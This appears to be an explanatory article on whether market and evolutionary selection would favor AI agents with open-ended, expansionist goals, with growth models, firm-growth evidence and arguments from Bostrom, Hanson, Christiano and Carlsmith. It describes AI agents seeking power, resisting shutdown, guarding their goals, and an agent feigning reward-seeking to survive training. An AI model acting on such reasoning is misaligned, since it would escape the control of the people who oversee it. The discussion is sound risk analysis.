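# Does competition favor AI agents with open-ended goals?

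## What is the argument that competition favors AI agents with open-ended goals?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues an objective over many steps with little supervision. In the common design, a person states the objective in ordinary language, a language model makes a plan, and surrounding software carries it out and revises it as results come in. An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) says such agents could have enormous economic value because they can do work that people now do.

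Researchers who study the risks of AI agents worry that even agents with ordinary goals might seek power, because power helps with most goals. Many goals require only limited resources, however, and an agent that has enough for its goal has little reason to seek more, so a world of such agents looks fairly safe. But according to the selection argument, a few agents or firms that always want more would outgrow the rest and eventually hold most resources, even if the typical agent has modest goals.

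### Instrumental pressure

Instrumental pressure is the incentive to gain resources, safety and influence because they help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form, instrumental convergence, in 2012. He argued that some things raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Staying in existence is one example, since an agent can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off. Tarsney's list of candidates also includes keeping one's goals unchanged, gaining resources and information, thinking better and keeping options open.

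An agent may have an incentive to seek power and still not seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claims that power would help an agent, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if escape were certain, out of regard for other people and the rule of law. Tarsney, who is more sympathetic to the power-seeking argument, proves that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing something about its final goals. The ranking becomes more useful when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

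### Open-ended and satiable goals

Suppose one agent must keep a warehouse stocked for the coming year, another must maximize the profit of the company that owns the warehouse, and each receives an extra $10 million. The stocking agent might buy spare inventory, sign a second supplier and install a backup generator. Once the chance of an empty shelf is down to a fraction of a percent, spending the rest of the money would add almost nothing to its success. The profit agent can buy a second warehouse, then a trucking firm, and use the returns on each purchase to pay for the next.

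Let V(R) be the best success an agent can expect with resources R. With an open-ended goal, V keeps rising as R rises. With a satiable goal, some limited amount R\* already brings V to its maximum, or within a small margin ε of it. Resources beyond R\* can add at most ε, so the agent has no reason to accept a loss or risk larger than that. A fight with humans over resources would risk nearly everything the agent has achieved for a gain of at most ε. Some instrumental pressure remains, since the stocking agent still has a reason to avoid shutdown, and a reason to pile up safeguards if it gives up nothing to get them.

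Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, draw a similar distinction between open-ended goals such as "maximize pleasure", which have no limits in time or space, and closed-ended goals such as "have fun tonight". They use it to answer the objection that a moderate amount of power serves most goals about as well as an extreme amount, arguing that the extreme amount serves many open-ended goals better. A goal with a time limit can still be insatiable. For example, "earn as much as possible tonight" expires in the morning, but no amount earned before then is enough. A bounded agent can have either kind of limit. Its goal is satiable or otherwise limited in scope, so it stops expanding at some point. An expansionist agent keeps using what it gains to grow further, whatever its reason.

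Those last words matter because an agent can have an open-ended goal without growing. For example, a profit-maximizing agent does not grow if its owner withdraws every dollar.

An agent with several goals is open-ended if even one of them is. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to a person who wants only so much oxygen but may want to go on improving the world indefinitely, and whose wants taken together are therefore insatiable. By the same reasoning, the stocking agent becomes open-ended as soon as somebody adds "and raise sales as far as you can". A satiable goal can still be useful to a developer. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers consider granting an AI's unintended wishes when these take little to satisfy, because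 refusing them needlessly turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one.

### When selection applies

Selection is change in a population that happens because some variants last longer, leave more copies or gain resources faster than others. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for it, none of them specific to living things: variation, heredity and differential propagation.

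AI agents can vary in their system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer writes for a model), underlying model, tools, budget or owner. Two copies of one model can grow at different rates if one owner reinvests the earnings and the other spends them. Heredity can be exact, as when a company copies a prompt or a model's weights, or loose, as when engineers train a new model on an old one's outputs (distillation) or a rival imitates a product that sells. Differential propagation means that some variants bring in more revenue, and so obtain more compute, customers and market share, while others lose funding and disappear.

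*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that met all three conditions. Twenty agents, all running the same model but with different prompts, answered arithmetic problems for pay. Each began with 1,000 units of currency. An agent whose balance fell below zero was replaced by a new agent, whose prompt was a reworded copy of one from the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory, got no feedback and never learned how the market paid, so none could plan to survive. Populations under two different payment rules still changed in opposite directions. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) argue that selection works the same way in the wider economy, where families of models replicate through deployment and distillation, vary through training, and compete for compute, capital and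 attention without any system needing to intend to reproduce.

People still do much of the choosing among AI systems. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems is gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score on a training objective set by developers. Selection is called domestication when people decide which systems to keep, copy and change, as they did with cattle and wheat. It is called blind selection when systems spread by their own success and nobody chooses among them. Either process can act on the agent's goal, its habit of reinvesting, or the firm that owns it.

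### Where the idea comes from

Lo and Zhao trace the idea back to Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because machines depended on people to exist. The economic half of the argument comes from Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Economists usually assumed that firms maximize profit. Alchian replied that nobody facing an uncertain future knows how to do that, but markets still select firms by their results. He imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where traffic will continue, even though no traveler planned well. In Alchian's analogy, imitation, innovation and positive profits correspond to heredity, mutation and natural selection. To survive, a firm needs only positive profits, which come from beating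 its actual rivals, rather than the highest profits possible.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applied selection to a race to colonize space. Colonists settle an "oasis" such as a star, grow there, and launch seeds toward the next. Let x be the distance between a colony and its successor, T the time between their foundings, and G the expected number of seeds from each colony that survive the trip. Hanson shows that the colonists at the front will be those whose strategy maximizes x/T while keeping G at 1 or more. If a strategy at the front had a G well above 1, a variant could trade some of that growth for speed and pull ahead. This outcome at the front doesn't depend on what most colonists prefer. Hanson explicitly assumes that values vary or mutate enough, colonies act independently, the race lasts long enough, and nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases.

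Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, applies the argument to "uploads", human minds that run as software and can copy themselves. Some uploads keep their hobbies, friendships and love of music, while others drop everything that gives them no competitive advantage. Bostrom argues that the second kind prevails even if it starts as a minority. Hendrycks (2023) applies the same reasoning to AI, with competition among AI developers as the driving force, and argues that AI systems will eventually meet Lewontin's conditions outside the laboratory. Researchers still disagree about how soon. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, defend their warning about AI that evolves without control. Boudry agrees that the threat would be grave but thinks they overstate how near it is.

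### The argument in steps

With AI agents in the place of firms, colonists and uploads, the argument runs like this:

1. Some agents, or some of the firms that own agents, have open-ended goals.
2. These agents and firms grow faster than bounded ones, because they reinvest where bounded ones stop.
3. Their growth advantage persists, and passes to their copies, successors and imitators.
4. Nothing else offsets the advantage.
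5. So agents and firms with open-ended goals come to hold most resources.
6. So instrumental pressure acts on whoever holds most resources, even if most AI designs are bounded.

Premise 1 is true if there are even a handful of cases. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite earlier arguments that developers have strong incentives to build agents with open-ended goals. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that some people alive today would copy themselves many times and give up leisure if that helped them spread. He also doesn't expect a society to prevent every such variant from arising unless it bans experimentation altogether.

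The growth advantage in premise 2 is the difference between two agents' growth rates. The profit agent with its second warehouse has this advantage over the stocking agent with its generator. Bostrom's version of the argument depends on efficiency as well as on how much an agent wants to grow. An upload that insists on doing its own arithmetic when a specialist would do it more cheaply is like a person who grows vegetables for pleasure, and it earns less than its rivals.

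Premise 3 concerns heredity. An agent that means to reach its goal has a reason to protect that goal from change, so instrumental pressure helps preserve open-ended goals. The same is true of bounded goals, and either kind of agent can be copied exactly as software. Bostrom still sees an asymmetry. If agents with modest aims sometimes become expansionists, or produce expansionist successors, the modest population will shrink unless at least as many change back.

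Premise 4 has the widest scope because it rules out many things. For it to hold, faster growth must not bring a matching risk of a loss from which an agent cannot recover, such as bankruptcy or deletion. Customers must not prefer restraint strongly enough to matter, rivals must not combine against the fastest grower, and governments must not tax or license the advantage away. Bostrom says the premise would fail under a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. He thinks a lesser power that restrained its own expansionists would fall behind powers that did not.

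Given enough time, step 5 follows from the premises by arithmetic. Step 6 concerns an incentive, so Thorstad's distinctions apply to it. An agent under instrumental pressure may not act on that pressure, and if it does, it may not go to extremes. If the owner holds the open-ended goal and the AI is a bounded tool, the pressure falls on the owner.

### More agents, more resources, more control

People who say that expansionists would "take over" may mean any of three outcomes. One is that expansionist agents become more common than other agents. Being more common means little by itself, because software is easy to copy. Lo and Zhao recount that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026, but their number gave those agents no claim to the computers or the proceeds.

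Another outcome, the one step 5 describes, is that one type comes to hold a larger share of all resources. A type can lose share without losing any resources. Suppose bounded firms hold 99 units of wealth and expansionist firms hold 1. If the expansionists grow to 891 units and the bounded firms keep their 99, the bounded firms' share falls from 99% to 10%. Bostrom distinguishes this from the usual biological case, in which the winners take over the losers' resources and the losers die out.

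Control over others, meaning the ability to decide what they may do or to take what they have, is different from a large share of wealth. A firm with a small share has some control if it owns the only port that its rivals can ship through, while a firm with most of the wealth may have little if courts protect everyone's property and voters choose the government. The disempowerment of humanity that Thorstad discusses is a loss of control, which does not appear in steps 1 to 5. Bostrom doubts that a party could hold the larger share for long without also gaining control. The stronger party might seize property in a coup, take it in a series of small assaults, or influence governments to pass laws in its favor. Even if owners with modest aims kept everything they had, Bostrom would still call the outcome a disaster, because the expansionists would have used up unclaimed resources that could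 have served better purposes.

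## How does a small growth advantage become a majority of resources?

Step 5 of the argument, in which expansionists come to hold most resources, depends on compounding. A type that grows slightly faster than the rest gains share every year, and unless something interrupts this, it ends up with nearly everything. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a reply to Hendrycks, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model of the selection argument, like the many in evolutionary biology and economics. He wanted the model to allow for people's choices among AIs, since people will copy and recommend the systems that please them.

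### The odds formula

Let E be the combined resources of all expansionist agents and B the combined resources of all bounded ones. If E grows at a constant rate g_E and B at a constant rate g_B, then after t years they have multiplied by e^(g_E·t) and e^(g_B·t). The ratio E/B gives the odds of the expansionist type, meaning its share divided by everyone else's share. Dividing one growth factor by the other gives:

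odds after t years = starting odds × e^(s·t), where s = g_E − g_B

Here s is the growth advantage, the difference between the two types' growth rates, so any growth they have in common cancels out. Expansionists gain share just as fast when they grow at 25% a year and the other type grows at 5% as when they grow at 20% and the other type doesn't grow.

Suppose expansionists start with 1% of all resources. Their odds, meaning the ratio of their resources to everyone else's, are then 1 to 99. To hold half of all resources they need odds of 1 to 1, so the odds must grow by a factor of 99. That happens when the growth advantage s multiplied by the time t equals the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6. The waiting time is therefore 4.6 divided by the advantage, as in the top row of this table.

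| Starting share | Time to reach half at s = 5% a year | At s = 20% | At s = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92 years | 23 years | 4.6 years |
| 0.01% | 184 years | 46 years | 9.2 years |
| One millionth | 276 years | 69 years | 14 years |

The rates compound continuously, so an advantage of 100% a year multiplies the ratio of expansionists' resources to everyone else's by about 2.7 each year. The argument can begin with only a few expansionists because their starting share affects the time to reach a majority much less than their growth advantage does. Cutting the starting share from one hundredth to one millionth only triples that time, while cutting the advantage from 100% to 5% makes it twenty times longer.

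The same result can be written as a rate of change. If x is the expansionist share, then:

dx/dt = s·x·(1 − x)

Biologists use the replicator equation to follow competing variants. It says that a type's share grows at a rate equal to its own growth rate minus the average for the whole population. When there are only two types, the expansionists' share rises slowly when it is near zero, fastest when it is one half, and slowly again when it is near 1. With a growth advantage of 20% a year, expansionists who start with 1% of resources hold 7% after ten years, 36% after twenty and 80% after thirty.

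Neither formula contains a goal. An agent's goal affects its share only by changing how fast its resources grow.

### Losing share without losing anything

A bounded agent may grow as fast as any other until it has enough. Suppose the warehouse-stocking agent needs $50 million to make an empty shelf very unlikely. Until it has that much, it has much the same reason to reinvest as the profit-maximizing agent, and the profit-maximizing agent's growth advantage, s, may be zero. When the warehouse agent reaches $50 million, it stops growing, so s equals the profit-maximizing agent's entire growth rate.

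If the profit agent also has $50 million at that moment and grows at 10% a year, it has $450 million after 22 years. The stocking agent's share has fallen from 50% to 10%, though its shelves are as full as before. It is worse off only if the other agent's growth reduces what $50 million can buy, for example by bidding up the price of warehouses. If most bounded agents have high caps, they and the expansionists may grow at similar rates for years before the expansionists' share begins to rise.

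### Returns to scale

Constant growth rates imply that an agent with twice the resources gains twice as much each year. Often it won't. A firm takes its best opportunities first, and a larger organization is harder to run. Dosi, Grazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Firm Growth*, write the relation between a firm's size in one year and the next as:

log size next year = α + θ × log size this year + luck

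The constant α represents growth common to the whole industry. When θ equals 1, a firm's expected growth rate does not depend on its size. This pattern is called Gibrat's law, after the French economist Robert Gibrat, who proposed it in 1931. A θ above 1 implies a lasting drift toward monopoly, while a θ well below 1 means that firms move back toward some typical size.

Small departures of θ from 1 change the outcome a great deal. Imagine 100 firms of equal size, one of them an expansionist whose log size gets an extra 0.20 every year. With θ = 1, its lead in log size grows without limit. With θ = 0.9, a tenth of the lead disappears each year, so the lead stops growing when it reaches 0.20/0.10 = 2. The expansionist is then e², or about 7.4, times as large as a typical rival and holds 7% of the total. With θ = 0.95, it ends up with 36%. To hold half, it needs a θ of about 0.957 or more. If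 θ is above 1, firms that are already large grow faster, and these may be bounded firms that are still far from their caps.

Economists have tested Gibrat's law, which says that a firm's growth rate doesn't depend on its size, for decades. Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik reviewed about 60 studies in *Gibrat's Law* and concluded that the law doesn't hold in general but isn't consistently rejected either. It holds best among the largest firms and in some service industries. The results depend heavily on whether a study counts firms that disappear, because small firms that survive tend to grow faster than large ones, but small firms also fail more often. Evans looked at surviving firms in 100 US manufacturing industries and found that growth fell with size in 89 of them. Acs and Audretsch also counted firms that closed, and in 60% of 408 industries they found no significant difference in average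 growth between size classes.

Firm age explains much of the apparent effect of size on growth. *Who Creates Jobs?* (Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda, 2010) used census records covering US businesses outside farming from 1976 to 2005 and found no systematic relationship between size and growth among firms of the same age. Small firms seemed to grow faster only before the comparison accounted for age. More recent census figures, cited in *Statistical Mechanics of Household Income and Wealth* (2026), show that job expansion and job contraction each run at about 10% a year for firms of every size.

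These findings give little reason to expect diminishing returns to reliably stop a large expansionist. A firm can also avoid diminishing returns by adding units, as when a retail chain that can't profitably enlarge its stores opens new ones. Santarelli and colleagues describe a study of about six million US workplaces in which Acs and Armington found that larger workplaces grew more slowly, but that a workplace's growth had no significant relation to the size of the firm that owned it. Adding units may be even easier for software agents, because an agent that has exhausted one line of business can start a copy in another, though the copy will need its own customers.

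### How long an advantage lasts

The odds formula still works when the advantage changes from year to year. It multiplies the odds by e raised to the sum of the yearly advantages, and that sum must reach 4.6 for the expansionist share to grow from 1% to 50%. Suppose the advantage starts at 20% a year and halves every five years as rivals catch up. The sum then never exceeds 1.44, which limits the share to about 4%. For the share to reach 50%, the advantage would have to take at least 16 years to halve.

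In Gibrat's model, no firm has a lasting advantage. As *Scaling behavior in economics* explains, Gibrat also assumed that a firm's growth in one year is unrelated to its growth in the next, and that firms do not affect one another. Early tests of the first of these assumptions gave conflicting results. Dosi and colleagues used a longer record of about 1,100 US manufacturers that stayed in the data for at least 30 consecutive years between 1959 and 2015. They ranked the firms by yearly sales growth and divided them into four equal groups. If growth were pure chance, a firm in the fastest group would have a 25% probability of being there again the next year. The actual figure was 36.6%, and three years later it was 30.4%.

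A few firms, such as Intel and the computer maker Digital Equipment, did much better, with growth rates that were strongly related from one year to the next. But growth mostly came in bursts. On average, a firm's best year supplied about 40% of its sales growth over three decades. Dosi and colleagues give two reasons to expect an advantage to fade. Rivals copy a successful product, and even without rivals the market eventually fills up. One successful product, like the iPhone, therefore doesn't produce lasting growth, though a long series of them might. The sample leaves out firms that failed or were bought before reaching 30 years, so it doesn't show the effect of fast growth on the typical firm.

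This evidence counts more against a single firm taking over than against a type of firm taking over. Suppose the growth of 100 expansionist firms varies widely from year to year but averages two percentage points a year more than everyone else's. Few of them would stay in the fastest-growing group for long, because good and bad years would outweigh that advantage. Their combined share would still rise from 1% to half in 230 years. To test the selection argument directly, a researcher would have to sort firms by their owners' aims or by how consistently they reinvest, then compare the groups' growth over decades.

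The best evidence that some lasting trait matters comes from *The Nature of Firm Growth* (Pugsley, Sedláček and Sterk, 2019). The study followed nearly all private US employers from 1979 to 2012 and estimated how much of the variation in firm size came from differences already present at founding rather than later luck. Founding differences explained more than 90% of the variation among firms in their first year and about 40% after twenty years. Ambition may be one of these differences. The paper cites surveys in which many new entrepreneurs did not expect their business to become large.

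In their model, however, firms head toward different long-run sizes. A promising startup grows faster for a while and then settles at a higher level, as the expansionist with θ = 0.9 did. This advantage is weaker than the argument requires, because a lead that levels off may never become a majority. Different long-run sizes also complicate the tests of Gibrat's law, because a study that pools all the firms can find a θ close to 1 even though no firm can grow indefinitely.

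Wealth has nevertheless become far more concentrated. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) found that the largest 1% of US corporations held 70% of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% by 2018. If the same firms had made up the top 1% throughout, the odds formula would put their growth advantage at about 3% a year. But the tax statistics group firms by size without identifying them, so today's largest firms may have replaced the earlier ones. Luck alone can also produce concentration. When growth is random and independent of size, some firms have more good years than others, so the gaps between them widen even if no firm is better than any other.

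### A shared pool of resources

Suppose bounded agents keep their 99 units of wealth while expansionists grow from 1 unit to 99, raising the total from 100 units to 198. With a 20% growth advantage, this takes 23 years and requires the whole economy to grow by an average of 3% a year. With a 100% advantage, it takes 4.6 years and requires about 15% a year. If the economy grows more slowly, expansionists can reach half on this schedule only by taking or buying what bounded agents already own.

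The later stages are slower. For expansionists to hold 99% while bounded agents keep their 99 units, the total must grow another fiftyfold. By the odds formula, this stage takes a further 23 years at an advantage of 20%, but an economy growing at 3% a year would need 130 years. A fixed supply is a firmer limit. If bounded agents own 60% of the land and never sell, expansionists cannot own more than 40%. Agents in separate markets may hardly draw on the same resources.

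Secure property slows expansionists down but may not stop them. It protects bounded agents most when the economy grows slowly. If AI makes the economy grow much faster, most wealth will soon be new, and keeping existing property will do less to preserve an agent's share of the total.

### New entrants and replacement

The basic formula assumes two closed groups, but real economies keep adding new firms. Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, models an industry that one new firm enters in every period. Each firm's output is set at random when it enters and never changes, and a firm leaves when its accumulated losses exceed its accumulated profits. In the long run, the survivors are the firms with the best combination of costs and demand, whatever their motives, and each is tiny compared with the market. Entry pushes prices down until even the survivors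 earn almost no excess profit. The model shows how entry can remove the profits that would pay for expansion. However, part of this result comes from Luo's assumption that each firm's output is fixed, which prevents firms from reinvesting their profits to grow.

Entry can also hold expansionists back by moving resources to bounded agents. Suppose that each year a fraction m of everyone's resources passes to newly issued bounded agents. Expansionists lose m·x in this way. What bounded agents give up goes to other bounded agents, so it doesn't affect their combined share. The replicator equation becomes:

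dx/dt = s·x·(1 − x) − m·x

The expansionist share stops changing when s·(1 − x) = m, which gives x = 1 − m/s. If m is at least as large as s, the share falls toward zero.

If expansionists have a growth advantage s of 20% a year and the replacement rate m is 5%, they settle at 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 75% of resources. Replacement also lengthens their rise from 1% to half of resources from 23 years to 33. If m is 25%, their share falls toward zero even if they begin with a majority. Starting from 75%, they would be down to 10% after about 19 years. Expansionists keep a lasting share only if m is below s, but near that threshold their share can change very slowly. If m equals s, a share of 1% takes 500 years to halve.

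Replacement works only if it takes resources away from expansionists, whether because customers switch to other agents, owners change an agent's goal, or a government imposes a levy. If new bounded agents get their resources only from old bounded agents, expansionists lose nothing and the original odds formula applies. Replacing the software is not enough either. When a company retires an agent and gives its successor the same budget and open-ended goal, m is zero, however often the company does it.

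Imperfect copying has a similar effect. If each year 5% of expansionists' resources pass to successors that turn out to have bounded goals, the expansionist share again levels off at 75%. Errors in the other direction help expansionists survive. In the case with m = 25%, if 0.1% of bounded agents' resources come under expansionist control each year, perhaps because someone rewrites a prompt carelessly, the expansionist share settles near 2% instead of zero. Biologists call this equilibrium mutation–selection balance. Steady replacement can therefore keep expansionists rare without eliminating them, and they will spread again if replacement stops.

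Data on ordinary firms give a rough idea of how large m might be. Haltiwanger and colleagues found that new firms accounted for 2.79% of US employment in a typical year between 1992 and 2005. If every new firm were bounded and took its resources from existing firms in proportion to their size, entry at that rate would eliminate expansionists whose advantage was below 2.79% a year. Expansionists with an advantage of 5% would level off at 44% of resources, and those with an advantage of 20% at 86%. These estimates favor bounded firms, since some founders want to grow as much as they can. In addition, Pugsley and colleagues report that about half of US startups close within five years, and their customers and workers then become available to firms that are still expanding.

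## Must an agent want growth in order to grow?

Selection acts on an agent's behavior, whatever the reason for it. An agent may keep turning its gains into more resources because its owner told it to, because it is saving for something, or because it wants to be large.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding agent that earns reward in training when its programs pass tests and get high scores from a second model. An agent that wants reward will try to do both. So will an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future, because it can't affect the future unless it survives training. An agent with only a set of habits that happen to suit the tests can do equally well. Training can therefore favor all three equally, even though they may behave in radically different ways after release, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral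 selection model* emphasizes.

An open-ended goal therefore helps an agent compete only if it makes the agent reinvest more, or more effectively, than agents with other goals.

### Gathering first and spending later

One reason to doubt that competition favors AI agents with open-ended goals comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). The assumption is that whatever strategy an AI with unwanted goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later put to any use. The name comes from the mathematics of games, where "stealing" a strategy means copying it. In a game such as tic-tac-toe, where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could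 make any opening move and then follow the same winning plan.

A paperclip maximizer, a benevolent agent that wants to build hospitals, and a bounded agent that must keep one warehouse stocked for the next hundred years can all buy the same factories, reinvest the same profits and put off spending. Until one of them starts to spend, an observer might not be able to tell them apart. While all three do this, the growth advantage *s* is zero, so each keeps the share of resources it started with. A latecomer that starts with 1% and copies the others stays at 1%.

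A bounded agent also needs a reason to copy an open-ended agent's strategy. The stocking agent that stops at $50 million could continue growing, but it would gain almost nothing. The strategy-stealing argument shows only that such an agent is able to keep up.

The same reasoning counts against open-ended agents that spend early. Suppose two agents start with equal resources and earn 10% a year. One has an open-ended goal of making paperclips and spends 4% of its resources on them every year, so it grows at 6%. The other has a satiable goal far in the future and spends nothing. After 58 years the saver has ten times as much as the paperclip maker. A more patient paperclip maximizer would also have waited, since it could make more paperclips later with the larger sum. Economists have proved related results about saving and patience in idealized markets.

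Christiano argued in 2013 that patient, long-term values would win out over time, as part of a case that the future will probably be good. *Should we expect the future to be good* challenges all three premises of that case and concludes that people should be deeply uncertain.

People may also be less patient than their AI competitors. Christiano thinks this would cause them a one-time loss. If people devote only half of their resources to the long run, they start with half as much but then grow at the same rate. In the odds formula, this changes the starting odds but leaves *s* at zero. Wei Dai objected in the comments that even a one-time loss could lose much of the future's value. Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy too complex for them to understand, or that an AI that respects its user's mistakes could compete with one that has no such user. Christiano answered that the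 user doesn't have to choose the strategy and only has to want the AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". He did worry that people would hand resources to badly designed AI systems that seemed like a good idea at the time.

### Growth valued for its own sake

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the assumption in a 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?". He asked whether some values would still lose even if developers could make an AI pursue the goals they intend. He thinks human workers can't keep up with advanced AI, but he set that problem aside because AI could do the work while human values direct it, just as parents can hire a security guard for their children without being good at guarding themselves.

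Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two dangers of competition. One is what he calls negative-sum dynamics. In an arms race, for example, both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Hanson's race to colonize space has the same structure if every colonist wants to use the stars it reaches, because all of them would prefer to burn fewer resources on the way. These dynamics can be hard to stop, but everyone involved has a reason to want an agreement, and Carlsmith hopes better technology will make promises easier to trust.

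An agreement of this kind is impossible with a competitor that wants growth for its own sake. Carlsmith calls such value systems "locusts", though he later regretted the word and suggested "power maximizer" instead. Suppose a locust reaches a new galaxy and can burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next. A paperclip maximizer would hesitate, because it would lose the material for an enormous number of paperclips, but the locust loses nothing it cares about. Offering the locust half the galaxy in return for slowing down wouldn't work, because it would just burn that half to go faster.

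How much of an advantage this gives is unclear. Planning to use resources later barely slows a colonist. A self-copying probe must carry a lot of data anyway, and if the extra instructions slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. The expansion of the universe puts more distant galaxies out of reach, so the delay can't grow much larger. Locusts gain a serious advantage only if they can go faster by burning resources that no other colonist would be willing to burn. If settled galaxies are also easy to defend, locusts keep only what they reach first. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics, and he is surprised by how confident some people are that defenders would win wars in space.

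On Earth, valuing growth for its own sake can be a handicap. A firm that sells below cost to gain customers may become very large, but it has less to reinvest than a firm that expands only where expansion is profitable.

Carlsmith describes several other ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal. The most competitive strategy may require suffering or tyranny, which good agents would count as a loss and a rival would not. Good agents may also have to protect fragile human bodies. Some agents don't care whether their successors share their values, so they don't spend effort making sure of it. It may be easier to persuade people of some values than others, and agents that reflect less may act sooner. Most of these handicaps have little to do with whether a goal is open-ended. A charity that wants to help as many people as possible, but never lies,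 could lose to a bounded agent that cheats.

He concedes that this argument is a little unfair, since he can pick the rival from all possible value systems, and the dangerous ones may not actually arise. He also doubts that competitors can be put in a single ranking, because A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A.

Carlsmith is also not sure that a world of power maximizers would be worthless. The maximizers would have to build spacecraft and solve new problems, so intelligence and learning would continue. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, such a world would contain a lot of consciousness. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, though he notes that this would give the weak little protection. The world might also be varied and constantly changing, somewhat like nature, in which he sees both good and bad. He still thinks a very bad outcome is plausible enough that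 people should not accept unlimited competition.

The remedy also frightens Carlsmith. Somebody would have to keep power maximizers from being created or growing strong, perhaps by limiting reproduction, space colonization and weapons. He compares this to Cronus, the Greek god who swallowed his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. An authority strong enough to do this could become totalitarian, or it could be incompetent, suppress newcomers as a guild does, and end learning and experiment. It might fail anyway, because selection happens at many levels, including inside the authority. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least from power maximizers.

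### Whether selection creates a desire for growth

Power maximizers might arise even if nobody designs them. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants. Humans instead have a jumble of desires that led to children in the environments where those desires evolved. Hanson argues that a mind that directly represents the aim of having descendants will be better at working out how to achieve it in varied and changing environments. He expects this of both biological and artificial descendants, under any form of government. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favor those who were good at winning its approval.

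Hanson accepts that people may be content to pursue their current values, but says that tendencies like theirs will then make up a declining share of future behavior. He sees no way to prevent this except stopping or nearly stopping evolution, which would require a strong government over the whole civilization and would risk slow decay. In a later addition, he concedes that some stable arrangements might preserve other values, but he thinks they would be hard to maintain.

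The behavioral selection model suggests a weaker conclusion. A patient paperclip maximizer does whatever produces growth, so it does as well under selection as an agent that wants growth for its own sake. Selection can favor one over the other only when they act differently, for example when the paperclip maximizer switches from growing to making paperclips. Hanson's prediction is more convincing if this happens often, or if agents regularly fail to work out that their goal requires growth.

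Disuse could have a similar effect. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes an AI that seeks reward during training only as a means to some later end. If training never requires it to do anything else, the parts of the network that represent the later end may degrade, leaving an AI that wants reward for its own sake. An agent whose developers kept training it to reinvest for decades might lose its original purpose in the same way. Exact copying offers some protection, because a goal doesn't fade in software that nobody retrains.

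### Arming against expansionists

Step 6 of the selection argument concerns the agents and firms that hold most resources, but expansionists can also put pressure on agents that already have enough. Suppose a bounded agent needs 100 units of resources for its goal, and a rival might try to take them. Suppose also that the defender's advantage is 20, meaning each unit of defense can hold off 20 units of attack. If the rival has 1,000 units and could attack with all of them, the agent needs 50 units for defense, or 150 in total. If the rival has 10,000, the agent needs 500 for defense, or 600 in total.

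A rival growing at 10% a year gets from 1,000 to 10,000 in 23 years. The bounded agent's goal hasn't changed, but the amount it needs has quadrupled and will keep rising as long as the rival grows. The agent now has to earn, save and perhaps expand, much as an expansionist would. If it can meet this rising need, its resources never fall below a twentieth of the rival's, so arming also limits how far its share can fall.

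The result depends heavily on the number 20. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote an older definition with a defender's advantage of 3, meaning that an attacker must invest $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses. At that ratio, the bounded agent would need 333 units against the smaller rival and 3,333 against the larger. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that the ratio may change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because attackers go around it. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, extra spending on both sides helps the attacker find gaps at first, but later helps the defender more as the gaps are closed.

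Cyberattacks are the most obvious threat to AI agents, and we can't assume that defenders have a large advantage against them. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that frontier AI may help attackers more than defenders, who already have to protect many systems against an attacker that needs to succeed only once. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thinks defenders could gain an advantage if AI reliably does the security work that now overwhelms them, but calls that advantage "far from guaranteed".

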